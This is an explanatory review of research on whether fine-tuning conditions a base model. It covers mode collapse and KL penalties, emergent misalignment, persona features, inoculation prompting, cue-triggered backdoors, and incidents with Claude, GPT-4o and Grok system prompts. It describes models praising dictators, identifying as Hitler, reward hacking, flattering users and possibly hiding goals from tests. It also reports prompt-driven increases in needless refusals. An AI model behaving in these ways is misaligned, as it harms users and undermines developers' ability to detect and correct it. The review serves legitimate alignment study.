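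Exact sampling from this distribution is intractable, so Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly rewriting parts of a text and accepting or rejecting each change according to its probability. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy from a sampler that is 7 to 40 times faster.

Karan and Du's method does not always improve accuracy. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied it with α = 4 to Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. On the 2025 problems, accuracy was 13.8 per cent, compared with 9.6 per cent for standard sampling and 13.3 per cent when the model always chose the most probable token. On 90 earlier problems, accuracy was 10.0 per cent, no better than standard sampling. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12 to 22 per cent. The cause could be the approximate sampler or the distribution itself.

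Where the method works, it shows that a base model can give good answers much more often without further training, but not that reward training produces the same distribution. In the ideal formula, the power distribution is the optimum for a reward of log π(x) with β = 1/(α − 1), so it changes the odds between correct answers. At α = 4, odds of 3 to 1 become 81 to 1, whereas conditioning on correctness would leave them unchanged.

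### Mode collapse

A model shows mode collapse when its outputs concentrate on a few texts even though many others would satisfy the condition equally well. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues discuss this in *Interactions with other approaches*, a 2023 post based on their paper about conditioning. They describe mode collapse as a systematic difference between fine-tuned and base models that should not arise in the ideal limit, and warn that there may be other, more troubling differences. They also raise the possibility that some collapse is desirable, since base models often write things that no human would.

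Researchers disagree about what causes mode collapse. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes it to the direction of the KL divergence that reward training minimises, which favours fitting one peak of the target distribution well over covering them all. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues had already argued in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025) that the direction has this effect only when the model is too restricted to match the target. In their view, the target itself often has only one peak.

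Their argument covers two cases. The first is a graded reward with a weak penalty. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds between two texts by more than 10⁴³. A probability smaller by that factor is effectively zero, so perfect optimisation itself produces collapse in this case. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum gives every output some probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, but the proof doesn't rule out probabilities this small.

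In the second case, correct answers receive equal rewards, so one that was rare compared with another stays equally rare compared with it. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse too, because they want every good answer to be probable, but it is the right result if the aim is conditioning. Their remedy gives extra reward to rarer good answers until all good answers are equally likely. For the film reviews, this would make "good" and "superb" equally common, whereas conditioning would preserve their ratio of 3 to 1.

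Imperfect optimisation is a separate cause of collapse, which the training procedure itself can produce when there is no penalty. In the simplest form of reward training, each step changes a text's score in proportion to its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. In the film example, the average reward is initially 0.2. "Good" and "superb" earn the same reward, but "good" has probability 0.15 and "superb" only 0.05, so the score of "good" rises by 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 and that of "superb" by 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04.

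| Stage of training without a penalty | Ratio of "good" to "superb" | Ratio under conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Start, 20% positive | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 90% positive | 23 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 99% positive | 113 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

These figures assume very small steps and no sampling noise. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves a similar result with noise. In a simple model with several equally good answers, GRPO without a penalty ends up always giving the same one. The updates lead to this outcome even though the objective does not favour it. A strong enough KL penalty would pull the ratio back towards 3 to 1 if training continued for long enough.

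### The strength of the penalty

In practice, penalties for moving away from the base model are often weak or absent. Yue and colleagues removed theirs to avoid holding back learning, following two published training recipes. When they added one with β = 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 fell sharply, although such a penalty should have the opposite effect. They made only one comparison and don't explain the result.

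Yang trained four GRPO models from the same base model, one of them with a penalty ten times weaker than the others, and tested them on 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts per problem, and at 4,096 attempts they had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than it had. Weakening the penalty made little difference. A fifth model was fine-tuned on reference solutions to some of the training problems, which gave it material that the reward-trained models did not have. At 4,096 attempts, it had solved 24 more problems than the base model.

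The average number of distinct answers per problem fell from 18 in Yang's base model to about 4 in the GRPO models. A model conditioned perfectly on correctness would give only the right answer to each problem, so this drop alone is not evidence of mode collapse. The drop is harmful on problems where the GRPO models converge on a wrong answer.

Stronger penalties can preserve variety, but they sometimes severely limit the success rate. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested six values of β between 0.001 and 0.3 on a small model. On one task, β = 0.3 kept the diversity of correct solutions near its initial level and gave a pass@8 of 83 per cent. On a mathematical task, the same value gave only 21 per cent, while a method that replays earlier solutions reached 82 per cent. The formula predicts this kind of trade-off, since at β = 0.3 even the ideal update raises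 a success rate of 1 per cent to only 22 per cent.

ProRL does penalise divergence from a reference model, but its developers periodically reset that reference, which lets the model move further from the original base model. GX-Chen and colleagues note that some versions of GRPO may accidentally penalise the divergence measured in the opposite direction. The optimum then follows a different formula, although texts with equal rewards keep their relative odds.

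Some developers rely on early stopping instead of an explicit penalty. Hubinger and colleagues don't believe the proof carries over to early stopping, but they argue that the choice makes little difference in practice. They cite a study by Gao and colleagues in which, at the same KL divergence, training with an explicit penalty led to a higher score on the reward used in training but not on the true reward it was meant to approximate.

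The film example has the same pattern. Stopping unpenalised training when 90 per cent of reviews are positive gives a divergence of 1.29 from the starting model and a ratio of 23 to 1. The penalised optimum at the same divergence produces 94 per cent positive reviews and keeps the ratio at 3 to 1. Comparing only the rewards can hide this difference in the ratio. PPO also limits how far the model moves in each step, but many small steps can still move it far from the starting model.

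A reader of the 2023 post objected that the Bayesian interpretation seems to need a much stronger penalty than people use. The reader suggested that training with a weak penalty might be like updating on a pretend dataset in which each example appears 50 times. The formula implies almost exactly this for graded rewards. In the earlier example of independent readers, β = 0.02 requires approval from 50 readers, and β = 0.001 requires it from 1,000.

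For a pass-or-fail reward, the repetition does no harm in theory, because it only makes the model more certain that the text passes. But that optimum is hard to reach in training. At β = 0.001, the true conditional for the film reviews scores only 0.0003 higher than a model that always writes "good". Random variation between training batches can easily exceed this difference, so a developer who uses a penalty of this size has little reason to expect training to preserve the base model's proportions.

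## Experiments on which condition fine-tuning installs

Even if training preserved the base model's proportions, a developer might not know how the model would behave on other subjects. In Jermyn's example, a reward for positive text fits both a world where people are kinder and one where the law censors negative text.

We can use Bayes' rule to compare these explanations if the model treats all its training texts as evidence about a single world. Suppose the base model assigns the kinder world three times the probability of the censored one, and 90 per cent of texts are positive in the kinder world but 99 per cent in the censored one. After one positive text, the kinder world is still 2.7 times as likely as the censored one. After 50 positive texts, the censored world is 39 times as likely as the kinder one, because positive texts are more common in it.

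The formula for reward training instead conditions each text separately on being positive, so the odds would stay at 2.7 to 1 however long training went on. The formula covers only the training prompts, so finding out what a trained network does on other prompts requires experiments.

### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

Hubinger and colleagues define the RLHF conditioning hypothesis as the claim that RLHF produces a predictive model that implements some condition on the pre-trained distribution. They worry that RLHF could instead produce an agent that optimises for high reward, possibly while deceiving its developers. With a predictor, developers can look for a safe condition and choose a reward that imposes it, but changing the condition may not stop an agent from pursuing its objective.

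They consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and describe two ways it could fail. A base model needs machinery for working out how people pursue goals in order to predict what they write. Training for helpfulness only requires the model to predict one helpful character, so it might strip away everything except that character's goal-seeking machinery, which would then control the model's output directly. Mixing pre-training data into RLHF or using a KL penalty could help prevent this by keeping the model capable of general prediction.

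The hypothesis could also fail because the condition is complicated. A prompt supplies its condition in the input, but after RLHF the weights have to store it. Without storing the condition, an agent with a simple goal could work out each time what would earn reward. If training favours whatever is simplest to store, it might favour this agent.

Even if the hypothesis is true, a reward for helpfulness fits several conditions. Hubinger and colleagues list "This is a very helpful AI", "This is an AI pretending to be helpful" and "The following text is helpful". All three lead to helpful answers in training, but an AI that is only pretending might stop helping when it has something to gain.

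To make the condition easier to identify, they suggest asking people for the probability that an output has a definite property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward, as in the earlier example of inoffensive text. This determines how strongly each output counts as evidence, but not why the output has the property. A rater who thinks an answer is 90 per cent likely to be helpful would give it the same rating if a pretender had written it.

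### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known experiment on unintended conditions, Betley and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to train chat models to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how, after 6,000 examples, a model would praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model.

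Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. The effect also largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but presented it as material for a security course. The model was learning to write nearly the same tokens in both cases, but someone who hides flaws in a stranger's program may well mean harm, while someone who supplies them for a class probably doesn't.

Conditioning would explain the difference. For example, if a malicious programmer plants a flaw in 90 per cent of answers and an ordinary one makes the same mistake in 10 per cent, each flawed answer multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by 9. Seven flawed answers are then enough to outweigh prior odds of a million to one against malice. But if the request is for flawed code, both programmers supply it, so the odds don't change.

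Real models do not update as completely as this. In the persona-subspace experiments, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave misaligned answers 27.7 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on harmful data. A model fully conditioned on the writer being a villain would probably give them more often, although even a villain might not give a misaligned answer every time.

Later experiments found the effect in many other settings. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) also produced it by reinforcement learning on reasoning models, which gives some experimental support to Jermyn's concern about rewards. They also found it in models without safety training. This counts against explaining the effect only as the erosion of earlier safety training, as the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes it.

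Harmless training data can also cause misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. These models became misaligned, whereas models trained on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model perceives ill intent in the data. Strange tastes may also be evidence that the speaker is not the usual assistant, which would make many other kinds of character more likely.

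### Personas

The persona selection model extends this idea to fine-tuning in general. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) summarises it as follows. A model learns during pre-training to simulate the many characters in its data, and later training elicits and refines one of them, which for a chatbot is the Assistant. On this account, fine-tuning on insecure code shifts the model towards characters who would write such code, so the model also takes on their other habits.

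Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such characters inside the models using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate features. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning and found that a "toxic persona" feature controlled emergent misalignment most strongly. According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), this feature activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pre-training data, and researchers can increase or reduce misalignment by strengthening or weakening it.

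*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features related to deception, manipulation, sarcasm and "jailbreak" personas, which users invoke to get around a chatbot's rules. It weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Strengthening single features in a well-behaved model raised its rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62 per cent. Adjusting them in a misaligned model brought the rate nearly back to normal.

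The experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct show more directly that the persona existed before fine-tuning. Four unrelated kinds of harmful data shared a small set of directions in the original model's activations. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to the original model without fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. But removing them from the weight updates left the rate at 26.6 per cent, so training can apparently activate the persona through other changes to the weights.

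*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also reports that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment. This is what we should expect if training works like conditioning. Bad code alone might come from an incompetent programmer, but bad advice on code, medicine and money is more likely to come from someone with bad character.

Whether fine-tuning causes misalignment also depends on the form of the data. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written documents related to the persona features, and this did not reliably cause misalignment. Fine-tuning on the same content rewritten as instructions and responses did, even in models other than the one that had produced the pairs. Cruel text in a response is evidence about the character who answers instructions, while in a document it shows only that cruel authors exist,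 which the model had already learned.

The persona account doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether that character explains everything the model does. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. If so, part of the change is not a condition on the original distribution, because the model is losing the ability it would need to represent that distribution.

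### Inoculation prompting

If a benign explanation can keep a model from drawing the wrong conclusion about itself, developers could supply one deliberately. In inoculation prompting, they fine-tune the model on examples with an added instruction to show the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. Two teams developed the method at about the same time, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. One is by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025).

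Tan and colleagues demonstrated the method on harmless traits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the model answered ordinary questions in English, often still in capitals. When they used an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

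The method also works when the traits occur in different examples. After training on answers that were half Spanish and half French, the model answered in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and in French about 40 per cent. When the instruction was added only to the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

This may happen because training on a token pushes up its score in proportion to one minus the probability the model already gives it. Suppose the model would start its answer in Spanish with probability 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The push towards Spanish is then 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it, about 20 times weaker. The instruction doesn't make capital letters any more likely, so the push towards them is just as strong as before. Tan and colleagues offer a similar explanation, in which the instruction makes the trait less surprising and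 so reduces the pressure to change the model's general behaviour.

A conditioned predictor would produce the same result for a different reason. When someone replies in Spanish because they were asked to, the reply is not evidence about which language they would choose unasked.

Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to prevent emergent misalignment. It greatly reduced broad misalignment from training on insecure code, unpopular tastes and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The models still showed the narrow behaviour they were trained on, such as writing insecure code, when the instruction was absent. Tan and colleagues interpret Betley's security-course control as another case of inoculation, because it also gave a reason for the flawed code.

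The instruction's meaning mattered. A prompt stating that the model's code often has subtle errors was effective against misalignment from insecure code, unlike a very similarly worded placebo that mentioned writing code but not errors.

Another experiment trained a model to misbehave only in response to a trigger. The data contained 6,000 examples of insecure code, where the request included a special sequence of characters, and 6,000 examples of secure code, where it didn't. An instruction describing an assistant that is evil only when the request contains "an unusual token" largely disabled the trigger, even without identifying the token. Simply calling the assistant evil had much less effect.

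Tan and colleagues also tested associations they created themselves, by first teaching the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. After this training, "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. It had not done so before. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than an instruction to use capitals, so the method does not always work as well with a learned association as with an explicit instruction.

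Wichers and colleagues tested whether models could still learn something useful from flawed data. The table's last column gives the correlation between how strongly a prompt brought out the unwanted trait before training and how well training with that prompt prevented the trait.

| Training data | Model | Unwanted trait | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs written only to pass a visible test | Mixtral Instruct | Reward hacking | 0.57 |
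| Restaurant reviews in which a mention of ambiance always goes with a high score | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Relying on the mention | 0.90 |
| Maths problems with praise for a user who is always right | Gemma 2B Instruct | Agreeing with wrong answers | 0.57 |
| Persuasive but toxic replies from Reddit | Qwen 2 7B base | Toxicity | 0.69 |

In all four settings, suitable prompts reduced the unwanted trait without much loss of the useful skill. Wichers and colleagues also trained Qwen 2 7B base entirely on programs that cheated. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training, presumably because it still learned proper syntax and how to follow instructions.

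The method can be sensitive to wording. On the maths problems, one prompt told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct, and changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. Preliminary tests suggested that longer training may weaken the protection on the programs and the Reddit replies.

One result doesn't fit the explanation based on surprise. Before training, none of the inoculation prompts made Qwen 2 7B base cheat, apparently because a base model doesn't follow such instructions. The cheating programs should therefore have been as surprising with the instruction as without it, but training with the prompts still reduced cheating. Perhaps the model quickly learned during training to cheat when the instruction was present, which reduced the pressure to cheat in general.

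### A condition on the prompt itself

The main objection to these experiments is therefore that, if every training example begins with the same sentence, the model can learn to show the unwanted trait only when that sentence, or something like it, is present. A test without the sentence would then find little of the trait, even though training had installed it. The training loss cannot rule this out, because it measures only the model's responses with the sentence in place.

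Critics tested this objection by repeating and extending seven setups from the two teams. If models were only learning a trigger, an irrelevant sentence should also suppress new traits. One sentence the critics used stated that Venus is the only planet to spin clockwise. Rewording the inoculation prompt thousands of times should also bring the traits back, because no fixed sentence would remain as a trigger.

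Both predictions were partly correct. When the critics trained a model to answer in playful French, an inoculation prompt meant to suppress only the playfulness also suppressed the French. Irrelevant sentences also suppressed one or both traits. Rewording the inoculation prompt restored most of the French and only slightly increased the playfulness.

Rewording was less helpful against emergent misalignment, and it removed most or all of the protection in the experiments with insecure code and reward hacking. Training with the Qwen models' default system prompt and testing with "You are a helpful assistant" was enough to substantially reduce misalignment, though neither prompt mentions bad behaviour. Some reported successes of inoculation may therefore come partly from using different prompts in training and testing.

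Other results went against the objection. In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, irrelevant sentences didn't suppress either trait on new questions, and made both traits generalise better. The programming setup was inconclusive. The critics used weaker models than GPT-4.1 and only one training run for each result, so some of the differences between setups may be noise.

They raised a separate problem with prompts that ask for exactly what the data contains. If a prompt asks for insecure code, the model has almost nothing to learn from examples of insecure code. Misalignment may then stay low because the model has hardly changed, not because it has learned one trait and rejected another.

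The original papers already included controls that address part of the objection. Tan and colleagues' placebo, like their effective prompt, was a fixed sentence in every example, but it didn't prevent misalignment. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions such as "Do not write any code in C#" worked much worse than prompts that asked for cheating. The experiment with Bob also shows that a prompt's effect can depend on what the model associates with it. The critics agree that inoculation has a real effect when it works well, but they could not determine how much of the measured benefit comes from the change of prompt.

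Rewording the training prompts makes them more varied, but it could also weaken inoculation itself, for example if some versions bring out the unwanted trait less strongly. If the trait returns after rewording, either the added variety or the weaker inoculation could be the cause.

### Misalignment behind a cue

The trait can remain available even when it doesn't appear in ordinary tests, whatever the reason. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński et al., 2026) studied training data that could lead models to identify as Hitler. One inoculation prompt told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known person from the 20th century might. None of the resulting models identified as Hitler without a system prompt, but they did so 90 per cent of the time when given the inoculation prompt.

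Slight paraphrases of the prompt that kept its meaning also brought Hitler back, but versions missing only "well-known" or "20th-century" did not. The models had learned a surprisingly precise condition, quite close to what the prompt means.

General misalignment was harder to contain. Without a system prompt, the same models gave misaligned answers 2 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for models trained without inoculation. Some test prompts raised the inoculated models' rate to 13 per cent. A different inoculation prompt, about role-playing, reduced misalignment only from 11 to 6 per cent. The seemingly benign instruction "Adopt a HHH LLM character", where HHH stands for helpful, honest and harmless, significantly increased misalignment.

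Tan and colleagues had seen a similar effect. They report that even the prompt "You write secure code" could bring out broad misalignment in models inoculated against it. A predictor conditioned on the prompt's meaning should have become less likely to misbehave. The models seem to have responded more to the prompt's subject than to its claim.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to separate the training condition more cleanly from ordinary prompts by using an invented "quarantine" token that ordinary prompts would not contain. The training prompts used the token in various phrasings, and every test cue that resembled them still raised misalignment. Cues that denied the model was in quarantine, or replaced the token with English synonyms, often raised it too, although the size of this effect varied widely between training runs.

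*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the model's internal activity just before it responded to test prompts and to the inoculation prompt. The more similar the activity was, the more strongly the test prompt tended to bring the trait back. This similarity predicted the effect better than comparisons of the text alone. So the condition that training installs may be a region of the model's internal states, and prompts with opposite meanings can fall in the same region.

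Inoculation makes a trait easier to bring back in some cases but not others. Wichers and colleagues found that models inoculated against toxicity were less toxic than other trained models, even when prompted for a mean reply. But in two of the six models they tested, inoculation made the model more likely to follow instructions requesting the unwanted behaviour. One of these, Qwen 2.5 7B base, also became more likely to comply with other harmful requests.

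Similar doubts apply to other remedies. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored a misaligned model to good behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment can still reappear with the right cue, whether the harmless data is used in later training or mixed into the original training set. A developer who tests only ordinary prompts could therefore conclude that the misalignment is gone when it now appears under a narrower condition.

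*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculation prompt as a trigger that further training could disable. The method collects the answers the inoculated model gives without the prompt, then trains the model to give the same answers when the prompt is present. This is the reverse of context distillation, because the model learns to ignore a prompt rather than absorb its effect. Because the training examples contain particular prompts, the method also has to be tested on paraphrases and indirect cues.

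### Predictor or agent

Many of these results fit the view that a fine-tuned model is still a predictor, with a changed estimate of which character it is writing. The persona directions exist before fine-tuning, a stated purpose changes what the model learns, and cues can switch characters afterwards. But almost all the experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and most began with chat models that had already had other training. They therefore provide little evidence for or against the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, which says that a base model remains a predictor after RLHF.

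Hubinger and colleagues propose more direct tests, such as looking for a prompt that makes the base model behave like the RLHF model. If such a prompt always existed, conditioning could at least produce the RLHF model's behaviour. Adding the persona directions to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct comes close to this test, since it reproduced misalignment without further fine-tuning. But the researchers changed the model's internal activations instead of using a prompt, and they started from a chat model rather than a base model.

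Another test is how easily further training restores abilities that RLHF seems to have removed. Quick recovery would suggest that the original distribution was still mostly intact. The reversal of emergent misalignment with a few hundred examples is some evidence for this, but it restored assistant behaviour, not the full range of a base model's predictions.

They also suggest testing for signs of agency and checking whether these increase with more RLHF or change with the reward. For example, researchers could ask a model what it would do if people wanted to shut it down, whether it wants money, or whether it would give an unhelpful answer now to be more helpful later. A predictor could give the same answers as an agent if it was predicting a person who wanted those things, so they recommend comparing the answers with those of humans. If a model seemed much more goal-directed than people,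 that would be some evidence that it wasn't simply predicting a person, though it might be predicting an unusually goal-directed character.

No test of this kind can rule out deception, because a deceptive agent could give the answers its developers wanted to see. The experiments with cues have the same problem, since a model that behaves well in ordinary tests and badly after a particular prompt may be predicting a different character, or may have a goal that it hides during tests. The fact that the Hitler persona appears only under precise conditions favours prediction, because the cue describes a character and has no obvious connection with whether anyone is watching.

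A more informative experiment would vary the cues about character and the incentives separately. For example, researchers could tell a model that a certain answer would help it keep its current goals, and vary whether the rest of the prompt suggests a cautious librarian or a ruthless executive. If the model is only predicting characters, it should respond to the incentive differently in the two roles. If it has a goal of its own, it should pursue that goal in both roles, perhaps by different means. The studies of emergent misalignment varied the cues but not the incentives, so they cannot distinguish these possibilities.

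## What deployed systems show

Companies that run chatbots shape the same model with both a system prompt and fine-tuning, and sometimes publish what they did when either went wrong. These cases involve widely used models, but they are not controlled experiments. Companies seldom publish comparisons in which only the prompt or only the weights changed. Outsiders usually hear of a case only because something failed, and mostly from the company responsible.

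### What the published prompts contain

Anthropic publishes system prompts for its Claude chat apps. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, they are meant to supply current information, such as the names of the latest products, and to encourage certain behaviours, such as discussing topics factually. The prompts do not apply to the API, through which other developers build Claude into their own software.

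Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains three versions of one model's prompt, dated 24 July, 30 October and 9 November 2026. Some of the content could not have come from training, because the model's reliable knowledge ends in May 2026. The prompt therefore supplies the current date, the names of newer models and the news that Anthropic suspended access to two models in June because of US export controls.

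Most of the rest consists of rules on topics such as malicious code, self-harm, financial advice and political opinions. Between July and October, Anthropic added a passage on doses of children's medicines and a list of mannered phrases to avoid. Ten days after the October version, it changed the guidance on voting. The October version included an instruction not to point users to a candidate or party on the basis of a personal characteristic. The November version added instructions for helping people decide, and allowed the model to name a candidate who fits a person's stated views, but not a party.

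Prompts can also change how older models behave. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, according to Willison (2026), a blogger who tracks these prompts. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) includes a version from nine months later that contains the same passage on children's medicines, word for word. To put the rule into the weights instead, Anthropic would have had to train each model separately.

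Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes fine-tuning as aimed at the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution. Anthropic also trains every Claude model to respond to signs of distress with care and to direct people to helplines, professionals or friends. The prompt covers distress too, in much more detail. Training gives the model a general disposition that API users also get, while the prompt adds detail, recent facts and corrections.

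### One model with and without its prompt

The system card also contains the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Anthropic tested Opus 5 through the API with no system prompt, and then with a near-final version of the claude.ai system prompt.

| Test | No system prompt | With the claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers to harmful requests | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests on sensitive subjects | 0.09% | 0.47% |
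| Child-safety conversations handled appropriately throughout | 86% | 99% |

With the prompt, the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer fell by 60 per cent. Refusals of acceptable requests became about five times as common, though they were still rare. Ideal conditioning on harmlessness would not have added any of these refusals. At these rates, the prompt prevents more harmful answers than it causes needless refusals only if more than about 15 per cent of requests like these are harmful. Even below that level, a developer may want the prompt, since a harmful answer can be much worse than a needless refusal.

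The API figures combine runs with and without reasoning before the answer, whereas the claude.ai figures come only from runs with reasoning, so reasoning may account for some of the difference between them. The comparison is also between a trained model with a prompt and the same model without one, so it doesn't show what the prompt would do to a base model.

Without a prompt, Opus 5 sometimes gave people numerical targets in conversations about disordered eating. The app's prompt forbids giving such numbers to anyone who shows signs of disordered eating. Anthropic says it saw the same pattern in past releases and that the prompt partly corrects it. For child safety, the company encourages developers who use the API to add comparable safeguards, because a rule in the app's prompt protects only people who use the app.

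### Fixes that come and go

One reason a company may leave such gaps to a prompt is that it is too late to train a fix into the current model. Breunig (2025) compared the prompts for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 and found that Anthropic had removed a set of short instructions about known mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in a word. Claude 4 avoided the letter-counting mistake without the instruction. Breunig concluded that Anthropic uses prompts as temporary fixes and trains the correction into the next model. The Claude 4 prompt also had a new temporary fix, a rule against opening an answer with praise for the question. Breunig linked this rule to OpenAI's trouble with flattery a month earlier, which came too late for Anthropic to train a correction into Claude 4.

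This is an outsider's inference from two texts and a quick test, and a more capable model might have stopped miscounting letters anyway. Some prompt fixes are kept for more than one model. The July 2026 prompt for Opus 5 tells the model to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Willison (2026) notes in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic added the same rule to the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 in September. Either training had not removed the habit or Anthropic kept the rule as a precaution. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) compares system prompts to warning signs, which often hint at what somebody once did.

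A prompt can also have side effects. Fable 5.1's prompt includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. In the example's answer, Claude declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison sent the same request, he got the same axolotl in almost the same words. He ran only one trial, and using the example's exact request made copying especially likely. The rule was only meant to exclude protected characters, so many other original animals would have satisfied it. The example seems to have steered the model towards one of them, much as the sentence above the invented reviews made one-liners more likely.

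Long prompts also take up computation and context window space in every conversation. Breunig put Claude 4's full prompt at about 23,000 tokens, over 11 per cent of the model's context window. For a question of 100 tokens, the prompt would be more than 99 per cent of the input. Caching reduces the computation. The provider stores its calculations for an opening that many conversations share and reuses them up to the first token that differs. Willison points out that the current date comes only a few lines from the end of Fable 5.1's prompt, which suits caching. If the date came at the beginning, the provider would have to recalculate everything after it whenever it changed. Caching doesn't free any space in the context window. Context distillation could, but every revision would then need more training.

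### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI used both remedies within two days when an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives this sequence:

1. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday.
2. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was also validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.
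3. Late on Sunday night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly.
4. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said the prompt change was meant to "mitigate much of the negative impact". It published no measurements of sycophancy before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. OpenAI still withdrew the model, which suggests that it did not consider the new prompt sufficient.

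In an early assessment, OpenAI blamed several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. This is close to Jermyn's example of rewarding positive sentiment. A thumbs-up fits both "this answer is useful" and "this answer is pleasing", and training moved the model towards the second. OpenAI had even described the behaviour it wanted in a document called the Model Spec. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the document has a whole section against sycophancy.

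The prompt may have been a cause as well as a remedy. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, quotes Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI as saying that the company launched the update with a system message that had unintended effects. A leaked copy includes the instruction "you adapt to the user’s tone and preference". OpenAI's longer account, published days later, is mostly about training.

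Testing the old and new weights, each with both the old and new prompts, would separate these explanations. Users saw the new weights with the first prompt, then the new weights with a corrected prompt, and then the old weights. OpenAI could run all the combinations but has not published such a test. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to refine both training and system prompts and to give users more control, since one default can't suit 500 million people.

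The timeline also shows that a weight change can be reversed quickly if the old weights are still available. Undoing this update took about a day. But a rollback removes the whole update, which in this case also included work on memory and fresher data. A prompt change can target one behaviour, and training a corrected model is slower than either.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X through the account @grok. On 8 July 2025 it began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without prodding from users. According to the company's statement, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a software update late the previous evening had accidentally added old instructions to the prompt. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account's replies.

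To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and observing what changed. It blamed three passages, which told Grok to be unafraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. According to xAI, these passages led Grok to put engagement ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce any leanings already in a thread, including hate speech.

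When a prompt tells a model to match someone's tone, the text that follows determines most of the condition. The instruction is harmless in a thread about gardening, but it makes extremist replies more likely in a thread of extremist posts. A developer who tests it on ordinary conversations may therefore see nothing wrong. GPT-4o's leaked prompt had a similar instruction.

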